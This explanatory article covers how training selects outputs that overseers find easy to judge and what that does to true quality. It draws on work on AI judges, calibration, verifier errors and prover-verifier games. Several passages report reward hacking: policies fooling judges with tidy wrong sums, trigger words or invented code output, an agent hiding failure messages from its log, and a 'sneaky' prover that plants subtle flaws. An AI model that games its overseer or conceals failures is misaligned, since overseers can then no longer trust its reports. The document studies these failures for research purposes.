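# Selecting for outputs that overseers find easy to judge, and what that does to true quality

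## What does it mean for an output to be easy to judge?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. To make it answer questions, write code or draft reports, developers then train it on scores. The model produces an output, an "overseer" rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The overseer may be a person, a second model built to imitate people's preferences, or another language model with grading instructions. The model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

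Overseers judge some outputs much more reliably than others. Anyone can check a short sum, while a long proof or a research plan may leave even an expert unsure. A developer who distrusts the less reliable judgments can favor outputs that the overseer can judge with confidence. But the developer wants true quality, meaning how good an output is by the standard that matters, and favoring these outputs may reduce it, because an output can be easy to judge without being good.

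### How a policy learns from scores

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers teach a language model to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a "reward model" to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this method shortly before ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

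A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. The score has no unit, and only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that a rater would prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first answer scores 2 points higher.

Some tasks need no reward model because a simple program can score the output, as when a math problem has a known final answer or a piece of code has tests to pass. Developers call these scores "verifiable rewards". Most work has no answer key, though. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post from Google DeepMind, point out that even coding is only partly checkable, because good code should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. People could judge qualities like this,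 but slowly, and a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, worry about the same problem in alignment research and diplomacy, where a few experts may give excellent verdicts, but only on a tiny share of what a model writes.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs, with its verdict used as the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it keeps rules and test cases for easily verified tasks, but has replaced conventional reward models for other tasks with a judge that uses rubrics, or written grading criteria. The model being trained also acts as the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, although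 the companies only partly document the practice.

Convincing a judge is often easier than doing the task, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton put it. When it is, training will produce outputs that convince the judge without doing the task. Raising the score without raising true quality is called reward hacking. How much of it happens depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how hard the process pushes toward high scores.

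The simplest way to apply selection pressure is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The policy doesn't change. A larger n gives more chances of finding a very good answer, but also of finding one that the overseer has overrated.

Reinforcement learning can change the policy a great deal, so developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The penalty grows with the difference between the two models' probability distributions over possible outputs, and a coefficient β sets its strength. In the ideal solution that Lambert derives, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. If an answer scores one point above a rival, its probability relative to the rival's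 rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a small scoring error into near-certainty that the policy will produce the overrated answer.

### Four answers to one question

A good answer to a simple question is usually correct, legible, convincing and judged with high confidence, so these four properties are easy to confuse. When the overseer is fallible, an output can easily have some of them without the others.

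Legibility depends on who is reading, while correctness does not. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) calls reasoning legible when it is clear enough that the reader would spot any errors in it. The formal version, checkability, requires a verifier to accept correct solutions and reject every incorrect one. An answer can be legible to a specialist who has an afternoon to read it but not to a contractor who has two minutes. Convincingness is how strongly an output makes the overseer accept it, whether or not it is correct. In that study, the verifier model gives each solution a number between 0 and 1, called the convincingness score.

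A school math problem shows the differences. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether? The answer is 41.

| Kind of answer | The answer | Likely verdict of a hurried overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Right and easy to check | Randy 5; Peter 5 + 3 = 8; Quincy 8 + 20 = 28; total 5 + 8 + 28 = 41 | Confident yes |
| Right and hard to check | 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 20 = 41 | Unsure: why these numbers? |
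| Wrong and easily caught | Randy 5; Peter 8; Quincy 28; total 12 | Confident no: Quincy alone drew more |
| Wrong and convincing | Randy 5; Peter 5 + 3 = 8; Quincy 8 + 20 = 28; total 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 | Confident yes |

The total of 31 comes from a real training run. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small model against an AI judge several times its size, and the model produced this solution after 57 training steps. Every line is right except the last sum, but the judge gave the solution 0.82 and accepted it. A careful person can find the mistake in seconds by adding up the three numbers, so the answer was easy for a person to judge but, in practice, hard for the AI judge.

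The total of 12 shows why confidence is different from convincingness: an overseer can be sure that an answer is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.03 reflects as much confidence as 0.97, and scores near the middle reflect uncertainty. Training keeps outputs that score high, so it removes those the overseer confidently rejects, as it should. The problem arises when the overseer must choose between the compressed but correct 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 20 and the neatly laid out but wrong 31. An overseer who goes by confidence may well pick the 31.

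### Where an overseer's confidence comes from

People can say how sure they are, but engineers have to construct a confidence score for a model, and their methods measure rather different things.

The most direct measure is a probability. Wang asked each judge model whether the final answer was correct, took the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and converted that difference into a number between 0 and 1. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a judge that assigns probabilities to named options such as "correct" and "incorrect". They asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because language models tend to favor options in certain positions.

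Another way is to ask the judge repeatedly and count its votes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind blog post, the judge votes eight times on each solution, and six votes in favor give a reward of 0.75. Judges that give grades also vary. Ye and Benton found that repeated grades from Claude Opus 4.1 on a single short story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Repeated judgments show how consistent a judge is, but they can't reveal an error that the judge misses every time, because all eight votes will then favor the wrong answer.

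With a reward model, the natural measure of how easy two answers are to judge is the score margin, the difference between their scores. A wide margin predicts that raters would clearly prefer the higher-scoring answer, but it doesn't establish that the answer is correct. Reading a single score as the probability that an answer is correct is worse. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and only 47% of the answers assigned a probability of 0.90 were correct.

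An ordinary reward model also doesn't indicate how uncertain its score is. To estimate this, researchers train several models and measure how closely their scores agree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect response high scores and two give it low scores. The average is still high, but the disagreement is a sign that it may be unreliable. This method fails when all ten models have the same fault, which is quite possible if they were trained on the same data.

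### Calibration, and how far it reaches

Whichever number a developer uses, somebody has to check its calibration, meaning how well it matches the facts. If an overseer is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Suppose 40% of the answers in a set are right. A judge that gives every answer a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on that set but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor make this point and report both their judge's calibration and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

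More important for training, a judge's calibration holds only for the set of outputs on which somebody measured it. The same two researchers tested their own company's judge. Among answers that it scored above 0.9, between 87% and 94% were correct on two sets of math and general-knowledge questions and a set of instruction-following tasks, but only 74% to 76% were correct on graduate-level science questions and on code. They suggest a plausible reason for the code result, which is that a model that reads a program without running it cannot detect the unusual case on which the program fails. On hard math problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. About a hundred new labels from code reduced the calibration error there from 0.142 to 0.090, so a developer who has such labels can correct part of the error.

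Plain agreement with people generalizes just as poorly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its prompt on 15 directories of code until it matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched human labels 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

Training makes the problem worse because it changes the outputs. The developer calibrates the judge on answers from the starting policy, then spends hundreds of steps pushing that policy toward answers the judge scores highly. Wang's judge, for example, was calibrated on answers from before reinforcement learning began. One wrong answer scored at 0.82 is no evidence against the judge, since a calibrated judge should be wrong on nearly one in five answers with that score. But if the share of wrong answers at that score grows during training, that would suggest the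 calibration no longer holds.

A judge model's confidence may also be unreliable to begin with. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and human-feedback training make models' confidence less reliable even when their accuracy improves, and judge models have usually had both. It also reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer from a user. This bias is worth checking for wherever a policy grades itself, although a judge that reads an answer with no stated author inside a grading prompt may not have it.

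### How easy verdicts enter training

A preference for easily judged outputs can get into training by three routes, and developers need not intend it.

The most common way to select for easily judged outputs is to reward those a verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues do this deliberately, giving their policy the highest reward when a solution is correct and a smaller verifier model also rates it as convincing. Ordinary training against an AI judge rewards acceptance by default, without the check on correctness, because the judge's verdict is the entire reward.

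Developers can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from an answer's average score across a group of reward models. Suppose every model scores one answer 0.7, while half score another 0.9 and half score it 0.5. Both average 0.7, but the penalty lowers only the second answer's score, so the first ranks higher. This method, which Hahami and colleagues call pessimism, is meant to stop the policy from exploiting an error in any one reward model.

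The remaining route is to filter the data before training a reward model. A developer can drop the examples on which raters disagree, on the theory that a split vote is mostly noise. Standard training gives some reason to do this because, as Hahami and colleagues note, it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. Lambert describes a milder approach that Meta used for Llama 2, which kept the pairs but adjusted the required gap between their scores according to how strongly raters preferred the winner. If the disputed pairs are dropped instead, the reward model has to extrapolate on the questions that divided people.

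Selecting for answers that are easy to judge might let clear and convincing answers displace correct ones, or it might do the reverse. If wrong answers are hard to write out clearly without revealing the error, then demanding clarity should favor correct answers. Math is a good place to test which happens, because researchers can hold an answer key that the overseer never sees.

The other worry is that safe, familiar answers displace better ones. Reward models may disagree about a short story because it is original or because it exploits a quirk that only some of them have, and a penalty for disagreement affects both kinds of story. Whether quality rises or falls depends on which kind is more common among the outputs the penalty removes. This is harder to measure because fiction has no answer key. Ye and Benton used a much stronger model in place of the human expert, which helps only to the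 extent that the stronger model's judgments of quality are reliable.

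## Why would favoring confident verdicts change which outputs win?

Even an unbiased overseer will tend to overrate whichever output wins. Suppose three answers are equally good and the overseer scores each with a random error. The errors average out to zero over many answers, but the highest of the three scores probably includes a positive error and so overstates that answer's quality. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Favoring outputs that the overseer can judge with confidence might reduce it, since confident scores should contain smaller errors, but whether it does depends on where the errors come from.

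### Random errors

If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winning score among three equally good options is too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, it is too high by about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post on the paper. Real differences between the options weaken the effect. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that when the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the top-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time, and its score is too high by 0.54 on average. When the values lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

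Overrating the winner doesn't necessarily change which output wins. If every score is equally noisy, the highest score is still the best bet, and the developer gets a worse output than the score indicated. The choice goes wrong when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment on the blog post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine can be off by as much as 19 in either direction, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, five fewer than the box with the exact label.

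Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each score with prior expectations before choosing. Suppose the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The overseer's score is true quality plus normal noise, with variance 0.25 for routine outputs and 1 for unusual ones. The expected quality of an output is then its score multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. That share is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for routine outputs and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for unusual ones.

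| Output | Reading | Expected quality | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected quality minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Unusual, good reading | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Unusual, excellent reading | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

On the raw readings, both unusual outputs beat the routine one. The unusual output with a reading of 2.0 has an expected quality of only 1.0 once the reading is discounted for noise, so a developer who prefers the confident verdict gets the better output. The one with a reading of 2.8 is still better than the routine output after the discount. But if the developer also subtracts one standard deviation for the remaining uncertainty, the routine output scores 0.75 and the unusual one 0.69, so the developer picks the routine output even though its expected quality is 0.2 lower. Subtracting the standard deviation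 counts the noise twice, because the discount already allowed for it.

An extra penalty can still make sense for a developer who would rather miss a brilliant answer than release a terrible one. It can also make up for an underestimate of the noise. If the noise variance for unusual outputs is really 2, a reading of 2.8 implies a quality of only 0.93, and the routine output was the right choice. It is just as possible to underestimate how much true quality varies. If the true quality of unusual outputs has a variance of 4 instead of 1, a reading of 2.0 implies a quality of 1.6, and even the ordinary discount was too harsh. The larger variance seems plausible for fiction, where an original story may be much better or much worse than a conventional one.

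Discounting matters more as the number of candidates grows. *A normative theory of luck* describes the same pattern among competing firms. With enough of them, the top performer is probably the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. In the example above, the best reading among 100 unusual outputs would average about 3.5, against 2.8 for the best of 100 routine ones. But the expected quality is about 1.8 for the unusual output and 2.2 for the routine one, so a developer who runs best-of-n on a mixed pool and trusts the raw readings would usually pick the worse of the two. In this case, a preference for easily judged outputs clearly helps.

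It helps even more when most candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that test well. If a change lowers performance by one point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, the test shows a gain about 16% of the time, and the system keeps the change. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average, so a real loss of one point looks like a gain of about half a point.

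A developer can estimate how much of the winning scores is due to luck by scoring the winners again, since lucky errors won't repeat. To find out whether a penalty for uncertainty is too large, the developer needs a slower, more accurate overseer to compare the routine winners with the unusual outputs they narrowly beat. If the losers are better on average, the penalty is lowering quality.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

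The calculations so far assume that errors are random, regardless of what the policy writes. Real overseers also make systematic errors, and selection tends to pick the outputs where those errors occur. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts the effects of different treatments very accurately on past data. Yet choosing the treatment with the best predicted effect yields one that achieves nothing, because the model's rare large errors occur exactly where its predictions are highest. Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the problem.

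For a policy in training, the pattern might be a tidy layout with clear step-by-step working. This may accompany correct answers at first, but once training rewards tidiness, wrong answers become tidy too, like the total of 31 drawings that Wang's judge accepted. The judge's confidence then no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Simple arithmetic shows what this does to quality. Suppose the policy writes 100 answers, and the overseer accepts 80% of the right ones.

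| Right answers | False positive rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| 60 | 0.8 | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 40 | 25 | 62% |

At a false positive rate of 0.2, filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 86%. At 0.5, it raises accuracy only to 71%, and at 0.8 the overseer does no better than accepting answers at random. The acceptance rate rises from 56% to 68% to 80%, so a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well. In the last row, the policy has become less accurate, yet the overseer accepts 65 of its answers, nine more than at the start.

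A high false positive rate would do less damage if it stayed fixed. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed training with a verifier that accepts a constant share of right answers and a constant share of wrong ones. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on the first share minus the second. Wrong answers gradually die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, the policy drifts. In the table, the difference falls from 0.6 to 0.3 as the false positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which would slow learning without changing where it ends. They also trained a small model to write Python code while flipping some of its rewards at random, and its accuracy changed direction where the theory predicted.

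A policy can learn to produce a word or layout that makes the verifier accept an answer, but it cannot learn to produce verifier errors that happen by chance. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference between these two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and gave it one flaw at a time, so they could compare its rewards with the true answers throughout training.

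Random flips in the verifier's verdicts mostly delayed learning. When the verifier accepted any answer that was close enough, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the reward did little to make the policy more exact. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word before mostly sound working and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracy of 0.6% in the "python" run and 64.3% in the "Certainly" run, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

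The two words gave the verifier the same kind of flaw, but the results were very different because writing "Certainly" doesn't interfere with doing a sum, while imitating code without running it does. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the false positive rate was very low at the start. A developer who measures the overseer's error rate only once, before training, therefore learns little about how training will end. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the policy can find and repeat them. They add that random errors can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty.

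A second check may not help much. Suppose a second overseer has the same error rates as the first, and an answer must pass both. If their errors were independent, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 86% to 96%. If the same eight wrong answers passed both checks, while each overseer rejected a different set of right ones, the share would fall to 83%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that such shared blind spots are common, because the errors a generator tends to make can be the ones a verifier misses. One reason, from *Variation in Verification* (2025), is that stronger models carry an early mistake through consistently, and verifiers catch the resulting wrong answers less often than they catch the self-contradictions of weaker models.

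Selecting for confident verdicts therefore works as long as wrong answers remain hard to disguise. Researchers can test this by measuring the false positive rate on the policy's own wrong answers at the start and end of training, using ground truth that the overseer never sees. Wrong answers from another model, or errors planted by researchers, may be much easier to catch.

### Effort that goes into looking good

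Quality can fall even if the overseer never accepts a wrong answer. Most work has several qualities that matter, and an overseer who rewards only the ones that are easy to judge draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider whether a school should pay a bonus for test scores when a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure.

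The best bonus rate for measured work depends on how much unmeasured work it displaces. Let B₁ be the benefit of a little more effort on basic skills, which the tests measure, and B₂ the benefit of a little more effort on thinking. Suppose each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces s units of effort on thinking. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best rate is B₁ − s × B₂, the gain from the measured work minus the loss from the work it displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and s is 0.5, the best rate is 0.25. If s is 1 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so any positive bonus does harm. For a teacher who dislikes risk, noise in the test scores is a reason to make a positive bonus smaller.

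The two kinds of work can also support each other. If practicing basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, s is negative. When s is −0.5, the best rate rises to 1.75, which is higher than if thinking didn't matter. In AI, similarly, rewarding clear working should improve correctness if writing out each step helps a policy reach the right answer, but it reduces correctness if clear working uses up space the policy needs to solve the problem.

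Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that paying no bonus is sometimes best. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, and the builder can shift effort freely between them and speed, any bonus for speed will lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. A fixed wage is better, because the builder will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. A related proposal is to split jobs by how easy they are to measure, with one worker doing the measurable tasks for strong incentives and another doing the rest for a wage. With AI, that might mean having one model solve a problem and another explain the solution.

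Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. They replace the worker's effort with a limited computation budget and assume that the policy's behavior partly follows the score and partly follows the developer's real aims. For example, two qualities might matter equally while the overseer scores only one, and the score and the developer's aims might influence the policy equally. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the policy puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality instead of 50%. The scored quality rises by 26%, the other falls by 37%, and their total falls by 5%. If the policy followed the score alone, the total would fall by 29%.

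Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but their proof depends on the fixed budget. Training can also make a policy more capable overall, in which case the unscored quality might improve, but more slowly than it could have. Wang and Huang accept that effort on scored qualities can improve related unscored ones, though they expect some loss wherever the relation is imperfect. Developers can look for this loss by having experts rate a quality that the overseer doesn't score, such as whether code is easy to maintain, before and after training.

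The builder in the example neglects work that the homeowner can't measure, but a policy can also spend effort managing what the overseer believes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study overseers who see only part of what a policy did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. The apparent value of the policy's behavior is its true value, plus any overestimate by the overseer, minus any underestimate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes this apparent value.

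Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can raise its apparent value without raising its true value, each by comparison with the policy that is truly best. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if the overseer overestimates it more, on average, and its apparent value is higher. It shows "overjustification" if the overseer underestimates it less and its true value is lower, meaning the policy has given up quality to correct the overseer's doubts.

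Their central theorem is that if training on feedback produces a policy that is not truly best, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees, and that the truly best policy doesn't also look best. The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so the gap between apparent and true value is larger for the trained policy. Overestimates must therefore have increased, underestimates decreased, or both.

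Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an AI agent that installs software and an overseer who reads its log. In their example of deceptive inflation, the agent can hide the error message when an installation fails. Hiding it earns a higher score if the overseer tends to assume that a silent log means the agent didn't try, rather than that it failed and hid the failure. In their example of overjustification, successful installations normally leave the log silent, and the overseer suspects that a silent log means the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to print long progress reports that the overseer would rather not read.

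In an interview with Filan (*33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*), Emmons, who worked on the paper, gave a household example of each. A child who would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, or can carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it. In the second case, the child really is cleaning, but more slowly, and is disturbing the parents while they watch television.

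Both faults require an overseer who misjudges what the policy is likely to have done. An overseer who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, even if they could observe very little. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but a partial version of it may help. When they gave the learning algorithm a correct account of what the overseer believed, it found the truly best policy in three of four small tests, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that test did not contain enough information to determine which policy was best.

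Favoring outputs that are easy to judge is more likely to cause overjustification than to reward false appearances, because overjustification makes the overseer better informed. Filan suggested that this could be worth some loss of accuracy, since a developer who knows what a system is doing wrong can design a better one. When accuracy falls, a hidden answer key can help distinguish the two faults. The policy is giving up accuracy for clarity if the overseer's estimates move closer to the truth, and is being rewarded for false appearances if they rise further above it.

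### Right answers that earn nothing

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right will often refuse to accept it, and training then treats the answer as wrong. For example, GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, draws several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

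Suppose the policy answers the question about drawings eight times. One answer is right and clear, one is the correct but compressed 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 20 = 41, and six are wrong. If the overseer accepts only the clear answer, that answer gets a result of about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training penalizes the compressed correct answer as much as the wrong ones. If the overseer accepts none of the eight, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

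Losing the compressed answer does no harm here, because the clear one gives the same total. Egashira and colleagues tested a similar case with a verifier that rejected right answers in a common mathematical format. The policy dropped the format and eventually became about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe another of Egashira and colleagues' runs, in which the verifier rejected right answers in English and the policy learned to reply in Chinese. So rejecting right answers mainly slows training when the policy can find an acceptable way to express them.

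On hard problems, some right answers may lack any argument that a limited overseer can check. Even when there is an argument the overseer would accept, the policy may never produce it. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can only strengthen methods the policy already uses at least occasionally. Overseers also reject a larger share of right answers on hard problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A policy trained on such verdicts gets credit for nearly all its right answers to the easiest problems but only about half of its right answers to the hardest.

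Dropping hard cases from the training data can be harmless if a model can learn the same thing from the easy ones. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses showing people only behavior they can evaluate correctly. In the paper's theory, feedback reveals what a person values if the cases shown cover every relevant feature in enough different combinations. The theory also assumes the developer knows what the person believes about each case. A person who judges only short programs might reveal a preference for correct and readable code, but nothing about qualities that matter only in large systems.

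*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, offers a more hopeful result. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human experts marked the same steps. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. If checking is generally easier than solving, an equally capable overseer should be able to verify all but a few of the right answers a policy can produce. But the comparison is a weak test, because a model that approved every step would judge correctly exactly the share it had written correctly. Beating that share shows only that a model catches some of its errors.

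Developers can look for lost answers by counting the questions a policy gets right at least once in, say, 64 attempts. A fall in that count doesn't prove the overseer is at fault, because Rad and colleagues predict that even with a perfect verifier, GRPO will concentrate on whichever right method was most common at the start. It is fairer to compare the policy with a second one trained for equally long on an answer key. If the second policy still solves hard questions that the first has lost, the loss probably comes from the overseer's verdicts.

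## Does training for checkable solutions cost accuracy?

In the best-known experiment, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write math solutions that a much weaker model could check, and it ended up less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. The difference is known as the "legibility tax". Much of it may come from the avoidable choice to have the model find the answer and prove it in the same text.

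### A game between a prover and a verifier

The experiment builds on *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which borrows an idea from complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weak but trusted "verifier". In the paper's game, the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes. The two cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. The verifier therefore needs to demand evidence that a prover can supply for true claims but not for false ones.

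Whether the verifier learns a reliable rule for judging the prover's messages depends on the order in which the two choose their strategies. If the prover chooses first, it does best by sending uninformative messages, because any difference between its messages for true and false claims would help the verifier reject the false ones. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. If the verifier chooses first, before it sees the question, it needs a rule that still works when the prover tries to exploit it. Anil and colleagues prove that this order leads to a reliable rule, provided one exists.

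In one of their tests, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of the image. The prover saw all of it and learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus or, if there wasn't one, of the most convincing patch. When the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover against it, the verifier still rejected about 99% or more of false claims. Another verifier, trained alongside a prover that always told the truth, accepted every false claim, which suggests that an overseer that has seen only honest work may be unable to detect dishonest work.

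These were toy problems with a single message and a yes-or-no answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the theory to several provers and verifiers, and Kirchner and colleagues applied the original game to language models that write out their working.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first define what it means for a verifier to be able to check a prover. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 to 1. The prover is checkable by that verifier if it meets two conditions:

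- **Completeness:** for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same family of models, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness covers only provers from the same family because a developer mainly needs to know whether to trust the kind of model that will be answering. Real neural networks won't meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers aimed for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of its right solutions and has a low false positive rate against a limited set of attacks.

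The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A single prover model played either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. It was rewarded for convincing solutions that were correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt contained instructions to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer, supposedly as a study aid.

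In each round, the researchers trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, then trained the prover against that verifier. They reset both models to their initial weights before the next round, so only the collected solutions carried over. If the sneaky prover found a trick that fooled the verifier, examples of it went into the verifier's next training set.

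Like an ordinary reward model, the verifier learned from pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution according to the problem's answer key. Its loss was −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right solution being the better one, plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. Before the penalty, the loss is 0.13 when the right solution scores two points higher and 2.13 when the wrong one does.

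The prover's reward was less conventional. The researchers subtracted the average verifier score for a batch of solutions to the same problem from each score. A solution with a below-average score received −1, whether or not it was right. A solution with an above-average score received the difference as a reward if it suited the prover's role and as a penalty if it didn't. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which average 1:

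| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Right and clear | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Right but compressed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and clumsy | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets its largest penalty for solutions that are convincing but wrong, which makes this training safer than rewarding approval alone. However, a correct but compressed solution gets the same penalty as a clumsy wrong one, as also happens with GRPO when an overseer accepts only clear answers.

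Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that avoids this. In the helpful role, every right solution earned its verifier score and every wrong one earned a flat −2, so a compressed right answer still scored higher than any wrong one. Training went worse. They think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the math. A very small model could still distinguish the two styles easily late in training, whereas with the reward in the table it did little better than chance by the last round. They didn't test the alternative on people, so its effect on human legibility is unknown.

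### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the game to checkability. In a "verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium", the verifier chooses its strategy knowing that the provers will respond as well as they can, and no player can gain by changing strategy. Under the theorem's assumptions, every such equilibrium is complete and sound, and every complete and sound combination of prover and verifier gives such an equilibrium.

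There is no legibility tax at this equilibrium, because completeness requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem. Any tax must therefore come from differences between real training and the theory. The theorem assumes that provers can represent any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, whereas a language model samples its answers from a limited range of possibilities. It also assumes that the helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, which isn't true of the reward in the table.

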